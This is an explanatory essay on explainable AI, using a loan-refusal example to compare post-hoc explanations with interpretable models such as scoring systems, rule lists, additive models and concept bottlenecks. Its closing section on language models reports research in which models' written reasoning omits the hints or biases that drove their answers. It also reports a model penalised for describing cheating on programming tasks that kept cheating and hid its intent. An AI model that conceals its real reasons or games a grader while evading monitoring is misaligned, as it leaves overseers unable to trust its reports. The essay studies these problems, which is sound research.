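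Explanations may be added after the model is built more because engineers are their main users than because of how organisations are structured. Of eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues listed, five served engineers, and none served the people affected by the model's outputs. Engineers mostly wanted to find faults in a trained model, so adding explanations after training suits them. Problems arise when someone passes the same output on to a customer. At the institutions that used the credit company's explanations, support staff could tell customers something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". That might alert an engineer to a problem, but it gives an applicant no baseline for comparison and nothing she can change.

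Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a framework for deciding why they wanted explanations. One research scientist reported that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that it sometimes became a box to tick. Developers can hardly design a model to provide explanations when nobody has stated what the explanations are for.

Most of the organisations with deployed explanations in the study belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than other organisations are. Research on practice also relies heavily on the people who build models. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), for example, interviewed 17 data scientists or machine-learning engineers and two product managers. Compliance staff or loan officers might describe the division of work differently.

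Explanation is sometimes planned before the model is built. To detect drowsy drivers, one company in Bhatt and colleagues' study trained separate networks to recognise signs such as yawning and closed eyes, then combined the results in a simple model so that anyone could see which signs had led to an alert. Many other organisations still used older methods such as logistic regression, probably because they needed simpler models, according to Bhatt and colleagues.

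Some companies have a reason to avoid models that people can read, because they make money by keeping their models secret. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, yet it does not seem to be more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple. A company would struggle to charge for a tree that anyone could copy. Because COMPAS is secret, outsiders have had to explain it by building approximations of it. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found that race was important in its approximation and wrongly assumed that it was equally important in COMPAS.

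There is little evidence for the commercial motive, though it is plausible. COMPAS is a single case, and it doesn't show why its makers chose a complicated formula. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that they worried about privacy, since explanations can reveal information about a model or its training data. The Daimler participants also noticed a tension between transparency and confidentiality. These concerns are reasons to limit what an explanation discloses, which is different from deciding to build an opaque model.

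### Duties that attach to the letter

Most legal duties to explain cover what a person must be told and seldom dictate what kind of model a lender may train. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) observes that legal requirements typically cover an explanation's content and clarity but not the procedure for presenting it. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, point out that laws don't prescribe how to meet the demand for explanations, so organisations have to devise their own approaches and compliance costs more. A lender that already has a model and must send an applicant a letter within 30 days will naturally look for a tool that extracts reasons from that model.

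The law can still affect design indirectly, because a lender that can't find accurate reasons for a model's refusals can't comply with Regulation B while using it. Financial firms in Bhatt and colleagues' study also had to audit every model internally before using it, partly to check that it was conceptually sound, but these audits took place after the model was built.

It is unclear how much the law influences developers in practice. Only three of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance as a goal of their explanations, but most of the respondents were academics, who rarely have to send refusal letters. The data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed at technology and finance companies, however, wanted explanations to help them comply with current or expected rules. Comparing firms that have duties about design with firms that have duties only about notices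 would provide much better evidence.

### Methods before definitions

Many of the researchers who develop explanation tools have put off asking what those tools are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has reversed the natural order of research by developing methods before it had clear objectives or ways to evaluate them.

To support this, they analysed papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the related nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. The model also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to these answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% included tests of faithfulness, 11% contained a formal definition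 of interpretability or explainability, and 11% reported a user study.

The researchers checked 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. An error rate of 12% would hardly affect the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is larger than the 11% figures. The text also says the papers are from 2023 and 2024, although the table of results includes ICLR 2025. A similar analysis of two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing found even fewer formal definitions (none and 4%) but more user studies (about 20% at each).

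The figure for definitions may also make the field look more aimless than it is. The model had to look for a mathematical definition, but Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say a problem statement need not be purely mathematical as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom. A paper on helping loan officers find data-entry errors could meet that standard without a formula.

They also found that about half of the papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. If the coding is roughly right, explaining models only after training is more typical of organisations' practice than of the research published at these conferences.

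The survey results make the criticism more convincing. The 34 respondents had used 40 different methods, including 16 kinds of feature attribution, but 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet about three-quarters said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, since a developer can find a real bug with a tool she doesn't fully understand, but an earlier study found that data scientists can be enthusiastic about such tools and still misuse them.

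Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. A paper should define its aim precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the aim, describe a concrete use, and try the explanation on people in the intended setting. They use the counterfactual explanation as their example of a well-defined aim, so a precise aim is at least achievable.

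Another position paper titled *Position* (2026) attributes the field's incoherence to missing causal assumptions and describes explainable AI as "causality in disguise". This diagnosis applies better to advice for applicants than to a plain account of a refusal, because such an account doesn't depend on what causes people to default.

### The case for explaining last

One good reason to build first and explain later is that people often can't say what they need from an explanation until they have seen one. The Daimler participants struggled to describe explanations for a system they already knew, and the first applicants to receive a new kind of refusal letter will probably ask questions its designers never considered. A lender that fixed its penalty before launch could end up with a model that is simple in a way nobody cares about.

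Someone also has to examine the models already in use, including those that firms bought from suppliers. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large modern ones. They do not ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt work that studies the insides of models mainly for scientific understanding.

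They also consider objections to putting foundations first. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should replace them rather than build theory around them. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about today's methods and could instead set goals and tests for future ones. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners now, whereas foundational work may take years. They reply that clear principles would prevent wasted effort and lead to larger gains in the end, though nobody can yet check this forecast.

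The last objection is that agreement about explanation may emerge from practice, since successful designs in deep learning came before the theory that is supposed to explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions getting more accurate on shared benchmarks. Explanation has no such signal, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion.

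This is their best reply, but it goes a little too far. The scrambling test made some progress by exposing faults in popular saliency maps, and the researchers needed existing methods to run it on. The reply is right that such progress doesn't accumulate as accuracy did, since a method can pass one test and fail the next.

The argument about research also doesn't determine how a particular model should be built. A lender with a precise definition of a good refusal letter could still train a model for accuracy first, generate the letters afterwards and test them against that definition. It would know if the letters fell short, although it might have to start again with a different model.

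A lender has the strongest excuse for leaving explanation until last when it builds its first model. By the time it retrains the model, it has complaints, letters that applicants misunderstood and reasons that staff couldn't defend, and it can use these to decide what the next model must be able to explain.

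## What changes when explanation is planned from the start?

A lender about to retrain its model can decide what its explanations must achieve before it chooses the kind of model. Developers usually start from a familiar form, such as a decision tree, and offer whatever explanations it provides. *Explanation from Specification* recommends that developers first ask users what kind of explanation they need. Developers would then design something that supplies it, or show that this is impossible because the information is missing or the computation would take too long.

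The proposal builds on van Fraassen's idea that the person asking determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. A chemist who asks why a neural network put a molecule in a certain class may accept only a part of the molecule's structure. Chemists already have formal languages for describing such parts, so the specification can be a class of descriptions in one of these languages. An early experiment tested the recognition of networks of points in which some central point is at most two steps from every other. A natural explanation is a map of the routes out from that centre, and an existing tool could produce one after a small change.

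According to the paper, this should work in science, medicine and forensics, where users have a rough idea of what an explanation is and nobody is trying to game the model. It suits lending less well, because lenders and applicants can have opposed interests. But the law already specifies part of what a refusal letter must contain, and a lender can add the rest.

### A requirement for the loan model

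*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) classifies what people need from explanations by source, depth and scope. The source is either the process that made the decision or a separate account of it. A shallow explanation gives only the facts the model used, as in a letter that says only "length of credit history", while deeper ones cover how the model used those facts or how the training data produced the model. The scope is either a particular decision or the model's behaviour more generally. Sheh and Monteath think investigators and compliance staff need explanations drawn from the decision process itself, while a service robot that took an odd route can give its user any plausible account.

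The scheme does not show how to write a requirement that can be tested. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) provides a guideline for doing so, developed for software that uses AI and informed by a survey of 20 practitioners. Under this guideline, a requirement should have only one reading and cover one matter. It should state who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does in response, and how to check the result. In one failed example, the requirement was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand", but it did not specify which parts were hard or when the explanations should appear.

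They left correctness out of the guideline, although the practitioners ranked it highly, because you cannot tell from a requirement's wording whether it meets a real need. Asking people does not fully solve this problem. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which users say yes to an explanation because they see no disadvantage.

For the loan model, the requirements might look like this:

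| Who | What they must be able to do | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Learn from the letter every single fact that would have reversed the refusal if it had been different | Change each fact in turn for every kind of refused applicant, and compare the results with the letters |
| Refused applicant | Predict whether a given change would lead to approval | At least 40 of 50 members of the public predict correctly after reading a letter |
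| Loan officer | Calculate a score by hand within two minutes | Ten officers each score 20 applications |
| Regulator | Reproduce the lender's decisions from a written description | An outsider reproduces 1,000 past decisions without the lender's software |

The numbers in the last column are arbitrary, and someone at the lender would have to defend them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) would also have the lender decide how to deliver each explanation, since a phone call may suit some applicants better than a letter.

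A lender can meet the two requirements for applicants without an interpretable model, because it can run any model again with one fact changed and report the result. But the requirements for the officer and the regulator rule out a large neural network. Whether the lender needs an interpretable model therefore depends on whose requirements it includes.

Some requirements are impossible to meet. The lender might want every letter to give each of the three facts a point value that is the same for all applicants, with the points adding up to the applicant's risk. No explanation of the loan formula can do this, because 40 of its points come from a combination of facts. The lender would have to drop the requirement or use a different model. *In Terms of Explainability* includes a stricter requirement, that an explanation be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context.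 The loan formula is an exact model of the system, but nobody has a provably correct model of why people default.

### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system gives each fact a small whole number of points and adds them up. To build one, a program minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every fact that receives points, using only whole numbers within a narrow range. Rounding the weights of an ordinary model is quicker but can reverse close decisions, so the better programs search for whole-number points directly. That can take a long time when there are many facts.

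A simple scoring system can make the same loan decisions as the formula without any multiplication. It gives one point for a missed payment and one for high debts, and the lender refuses the loan at two points. But the system ignores credit history, so it estimates risk poorly, and a lender that also sets interest rates by risk could not rely on it.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the output. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is a program that searches for the list with the lowest total of mistakes plus a fixed penalty for each rule. To avoid trying every list, it discards a partial list once it can prove that no list starting that way would beat the best one found so far.

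The size of the penalty can determine whether the model includes any rules. Suppose that 10% of applicants have missed a payment, 20% have high debts and half have short credit histories, that these facts are independent, and that applicants default at the rates the loan formula predicts. Predicting that everyone will repay is wrong 26.3% of the time. Adding the rule "if missed payment and high debts, predict default" reduces this to 25.5%, and no further rule helps. The program will therefore include the rule only if the penalty is below 0.8 percentage points. With a penalty of one point, the model would be very easy to read but would approve every applicant.

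Additive models can handle facts that vary continuously, such as age. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used a version that also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the prediction. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, which people can read as a coloured map. The program first fits the best model it can without pairs. It then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds the best ones, using tests on held-back data to decide how many to include.

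For the applicants just described, the first stage gives 9.2 + 13A + 4B + 30C. This puts the refused applicant's risk at 56.2, 28.8 points too low. The errors depend only on A and B, so the program adds a term for that pair and recovers the loan formula exactly.

The finished model would still display the original formula differently, because each term in such a model averages zero over the training data. The applicant would see 11.7 points for her missed payment, 3.2 for her debts, 15 for her short history and 28.8 for the combination, on top of an average risk of 26.3. These also add up to 85, but the original formula gives the same four items 5, 0, 30 and 40 points. The readable model also has a baseline, the average past borrower, and a letter that quotes its points should mention this.

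### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing would give 0.5.

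A less accurate method in the project produced if-then rules, including the pattern in Lipton's example, that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have denied them the care that kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it by changing a single weight.

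Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions sought help earlier or received more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that nobody had known about the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning method had produced no rule about it. The researchers had learned from the rules that something was wrong with the data, but the rules did not show everything a different model had learned from it.

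The curves also exposed a fault in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. Risk also jumped at age 67, possibly because retirement had changed people's insurance or activity, and again at 86, which may have been an error in the model.

An expert can delete a term from such a model without shifting its average prediction, or redraw the curve by hand. But reading the model doesn't reveal the correct curve. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, when it is dangerous without treatment, and the data contain few untreated patients from whom to estimate the danger. Patients with asthma died less often in the test data too, so the repair would probably make the model look slightly worse in tests, and measuring accuracy on past records could not have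 revealed the problem.

Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatment.

### Can an explanation of a black box be fully faithful?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start. An explanation that matched a black box completely would equal the original model, so the lender could use it and discard the black box. If the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant cannot tell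 whether she is one of them. Even when the explanation and the model give the same output, they may use different features, as was probably true of ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

Rudin's argument depends on what counts as an explanation. She means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour, and she is right about explanations of that kind. But "you would have got the loan if your debts had been below 40% of your income" isn't a second model, and it can be exactly true of any black box, though incomplete. Likewise, the few rules that a program extracts from a huge decision tree can be exact for one applicant without reproducing the rest of the tree. The argument therefore shows that a short explanation of a complicated model must leave something out, but not that it must contain an error.

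The lender can also run both models on each applicant and compare the outputs. This would catch the one case in ten where they disagree, but not the cases where they agree for different reasons.

Rudin's practical arguments don't depend on that definition. COMPAS uses about 130 facts about each defendant. If each fact has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants have at least one mistake in their records. The loan model uses only three facts, so 3% of applicants would have a mistake in theirs. Readable models are also easier to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and judges who can't see the formula may not realise this. A loan officer who learns that a missed payment was the bank's own error can work out from the loan formula that the applicant's risk should be 40, not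 85.

### Many good models, and many reasons

Rudin also has an argument that a readable model will usually be available. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

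R(ε) = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

A developer can treat a model as accurate enough if its error is within a chosen margin of the error of the best model under consideration. Rudin reasons that if the data permit a large set of such models, the set is likely to include one that people can understand.

Each step can fail. The set may be small, especially when the outcome is highly predictable and only a precise model captures it. A large set may contain no readable model. For example, there could be millions of accurate models for classifying photographs that all combine thousands of pixels. A readable model may exist but take too long to find. Someone also has to choose ε, and a bank that decides a million applications a year may reject a loss of accuracy that a small hospital would hardly notice.

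The argument for looking for a readable model is most convincing for problems like credit and reoffending, where much of the outcome depends on events that aren't in any record. When even the best model is often wrong, many others can come close to its accuracy, though this doesn't guarantee that any of them is readable.

The Rashomon set also has a less welcome consequence. *Explanation from Specification* notes that some researchers see it as an opportunity for interpretability, while another sees a lack of robustness that limits what explanations can reveal about reality. Both readings are correct for the loan example. Among the applicants described earlier, the formula's decisions amount to predictions of default that are wrong 25.5% of the time. The simpler formula from the first stage of fitting, 9.2 + 13A + 4B + 30C, is wrong 26.0% of the time. A lender could reasonably choose it for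 its simplicity. With the cut-off still at 50, the refused applicant's options would change:

| What is different about her | Original formula | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85, refused | 56.2, refused |
| No missed payment | 40, approved | 43.2, approved |
| Lower debts | 45, approved | 52.2, refused |
| Longer credit history | 55, refused | 26.2, approved |

Both models reject her loan application. Under one, paying down her debts would get her the loan, and a longer credit history would make no difference. Under the other, the reverse is true. Anyone can read both formulas, and a letter based on either would accurately explain that model's decision.

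The lender used only one of the formulas, so this refusal still has a correct explanation. But "your credit history was too short" would reflect the lender's choice of formula as much as it would reflect her. A lender that wanted convenient reasons could also search the Rashomon set for a model that supplied them. Stating the requirement in advance gives some protection. If the requirement were that people must be able to qualify by reducing their debts, the lender would have to reject the simpler formula despite its accuracy.

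### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She limits the claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or age. The results of Caruana and colleagues support her there. Their second dataset came from a large hospital, where they trained models on 195,901 patients to predict who would return within 30 days and tested them on another 100,823. The AUCs for both tasks were:

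| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, so people can't follow either as a whole. The additive model with pairs beat both at predicting deaths and practically tied with boosted trees at predicting returns. The table has no neural network, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. The oldest readable model did lose some accuracy, so a developer's choice of readable model affects accuracy.

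Rudin's other evidence comes largely from her own projects. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. CORELS, another of her projects, produced one of the very small models that matched COMPAS.

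In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO publicly invited researchers to train a black box on data about home equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which added up subscores for groups of related facts, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. Rudin wrote soon afterwards that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and she listed financial risk among the fields she had worked on. This is useful evidence, but she was looking for readable models and is unusually good at building them, so an ordinary bank might not do as well.

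These comparisons are also old. Besides boosted trees, the strongest rivals to readable models on tabular data now include tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. These models have done particularly well on small datasets. A readable model that only equalled boosted trees in 2015 may therefore have fallen behind on some problems, so a lender should run its own comparison. It should also remember the asthma rule, because a pattern that improves a model's test score can harm people when the model is used.

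### Images and labelled concepts

Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself, so a list of the pixels that mattered most is a poor explanation, even if accurate. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not why it scored one label above the other. Text is in between, because words have meanings, but a model that only added up points for each word would misread "not bad".

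Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, and she thinks developers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing those gains. In *Viewpoint*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) similarly call for neural networks that are interpretable by design, and reject both explaining black boxes and returning to traditional models.

A concept bottleneck is one such design. The first part of the network scores an image on concepts that people have named, and the second part uses only those scores to produce the output. The drowsiness detector from Bhatt and colleagues' interviews worked much the same way. If the detector wrongly registers closed eyes because a driver is wearing sunglasses, an engineer can correct that score and see whether the alert disappears.

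The design requires people to label thousands of images with each concept, and accuracy falls if the list of concepts leaves out something important. The first part also remains a black box, so an engineer can see that the network scored the eyes as closed but not why.

Another problem is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond what its label describes. Scores are usually decimals between 0 and 1. If developers train both parts together to make the alerts as accurate as possible, the first part can learn to score "eyes closed" at 0.91 in daylight and 0.93 at night, and the second part can learn to raise the alarm only above 0.92. The stated explanation for an alert at night would be that the driver's eyes were closed, even though the same closed eyes would not have caused an alert in daylight.

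In lending, the consequences could be worse. A model that read bank statements might have a concept called "stable income" whose numerical score also reflected the applicant's neighbourhood. The refusal letter would cite her income, and neither she nor the loan officer could see that her neighbourhood had affected the score.

Developers can make leakage less likely by rounding every score to 0 or 1, or by training the second part on human-assigned labels instead of the first part's scores. Both remedies may reduce accuracy, because the leaked information was improving it. Even with rounding, a network with many concepts can still leak information through which of them it gets wrong. Developers can test for leakage by replacing the scores with the correct labels. If the output becomes less accurate, the second part was probably using something other than the concepts.

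### When a readable form is not enough

Even a type of model that people can usually read, such as a decision tree, can become impossible to read. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a tree that must separate cases where one quantity exceeds another. A lender, for instance, might want a simple rule that refuses people whose debts exceed their savings. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate this rule through a long series of these comparisons. Sheh and Monteath consider the resulting rules as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. Giving the tree a better feature, such as debts minus savings, fixes the problem, but someone has to think of that feature.

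Size causes similar trouble. The additive model for hospital returns had more than 4,000 terms, so instead of presenting them all, Caruana and colleagues showed the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. That selection was accurate, but as with a refusal letter that gives four reasons, readers can't tell what the rest would have revealed. Showing more also has a drawback, since the apartment experiments found that even eight visible features can distract people from a mistake.

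Some explanations of transparent models are also hard to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds. One is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, such as the refused applicant's missed payment and high debts. The other is a set of facts that could reverse the decision if they changed, such as her debts alone. For a single decision tree, a program can quickly find the smallest set of the second kind, but finding the smallest set of the first kind is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as trees grow. It is much easier to find a set of the first kind from which no fact can be removed, though a smaller set may exist.

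Rule lists are worse than trees in this respect, although they look simpler, because finding even a set from which nothing can be removed is hard for both kinds of explanation. But these results describe the worst case, and Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that the computation remains manageable when a list has few rules. A lender therefore has good reason to limit the length of its list from the start, and to check that it can compute the explanations it has promised.

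Post-hoc explanation also has uses that a readable model can't replace. In a 2024 workshop paper titled *Position*, Nick Oh defends it for scientific research. He compares opaque models to human experts, who perform reliably even though they often work out their reasons afterwards. On this view, scientists can learn from an interpretation of a model without following its whole mechanism, as long as they test what they learn against evidence. A biologist might use feature attributions from a neural network to pick ten genes out of a thousand for an experiment. If the experiment confirms that three of them affect a disease, it hardly matters whether the attributions were faithful to the network.

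This defence depends on the experiment. The refused applicant has no equivalent experiment, because she wants to know about the lender's model itself and usually can't run it.

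## Does the same problem arise with large language models?

The refused applicant can't question the loan formula, but she could question a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply. If a lender gave such a model her application and asked for a recommendation, it might answer "refuse" and explain in plain English that she missed a payment and has high debts. If she asked whether paying off a loan would help, it would answer that too. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. With explanations like these, a baseline or an attribution method seems unnecessary.

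But the problem remains, because a model can write convincing reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Reasoning the model may not use

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), a language model runs all the text so far through many layers of calculation and gives every possible token a score. If the model answers "refuse" to a loan application and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning the model writes before its answer, so it becomes part of the text from which the model calculates that answer. But that text also includes the application, so the model might base its answer on the applicant's postcode while its reasoning discusses only her debts, and the lender couldn't tell this from the reasoning.

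Researchers can learn more by interfering with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the model probably did not need that half. An inserted mistake that changes the answer shows that the model was using the reasoning at least to some extent. Faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a lender could learn little about loan applications from a good result on mathematics problems.

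### Hints that the reasoning left out

Another approach is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)", or told them which answer the user favoured. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers the cues suggested, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the cue.

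Newer "reasoning models" learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. For hints the model arguably should not have used, such as an answer that came from unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 20% and 29%. More reinforcement learning on difficult problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

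*Lie to Me* cites a more favourable result from a study of three reasoning models, including R1. The study found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although it used only hints about what the user believed. All these percentages depend on the hints used, so none is a general rate of honesty, and a model released in 2026 could do much better or worse.

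It is also unclear whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not. The paper uses hints of the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and counts only the cases in which the model changes its answer to match. Suppose the hint leads the model to write an argument for C, and that argument leads it to answer C. The reasoning produced the answer even though it never mentions the professor. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it. Searching the text for the hint can therefore misclassify reasoning as either faithful or unfaithful.

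This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it would not reassure the applicant. Suppose her postcode led the model to write a harsh account of her debts, and that account led to the refusal. An explanation that cited only the account of her debts would describe the last step correctly but omit the influence of her postcode, which she would want to know about.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found something similar when they asked several commercial and open models to choose job applicants for interview (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models could also infer these characteristics from subtle clues such as a candidate's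 college. The bias did not show in their chains of thought, so an employer who checked only the written reasons would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks detected the bias by changing the applicant's details and comparing the decisions. A lender can check a language model the same way, by changing only the postcode and running the application again. This is also how counterfactual explanations can be tested, and it works even when the model's written reasons are misleading. It takes more effort than with the loan formula because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the lender has to repeat each run many times. A free-text application also contains far more than three facts to vary.

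### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often assigns the rewards. If it penalises any mention of postcodes in the chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring postcodes or by using them without saying so, and the grader cannot distinguish the two. In experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, a model penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks continued to cheat but learned to hide its intentions.

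OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes an obvious incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good. But it doesn't link the reasoning to the answer, and the reasoning can still change as the model learns to produce rewarded answers.

OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it is less able to detect what matters about the model's behaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because reasoning can be accurate but leave out a key factor. OpenAI's report suggests that hiding the reasoning from graders does not by itself keep it informative.

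A lender wants reasons that it can put in a letter, but training the model to write presentable reasoning could destroy the evidence an auditor needs. The lender could instead leave the model's reasoning alone and have a separate program write the letter, but that letter would be another post-hoc explanation, which somebody would have to check.

### Looking for concepts inside a finished model

If the written reasons are unreliable, perhaps researchers can find the real ones in the model's internal values, called activations. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A popular theory is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing each one as a direction in the space of activations. ("Feature" here means something the network represents internally, not an input fact.) A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller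 network that tries to recover those directions after training. It approximates a list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. The common training objective is to minimise the following, averaged over many texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Here x̂ is the weighted sum. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so most of the z values are zero. Someone then reads the texts in which a feature is active and labels the feature. They might choose the label "missed payments" for a feature that is active whenever a text mentions late bills.

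*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and separates four questions that researchers often combine: whether the autoencoder recovered the structure it was meant to find, whether the label accurately describes the feature, whether the original model uses the feature in its calculations, and whether the feature is useful for some task. For example, a "missed payments" feature could help an auditor sort applications even if the model never used it to decide on a loan.

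In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well autoencoders recover features from artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each data point. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider respectable. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each data point, recovered 43%. If the same happens in real models, a rare feature that matters greatly to a few applicants could easily go unnoticed.

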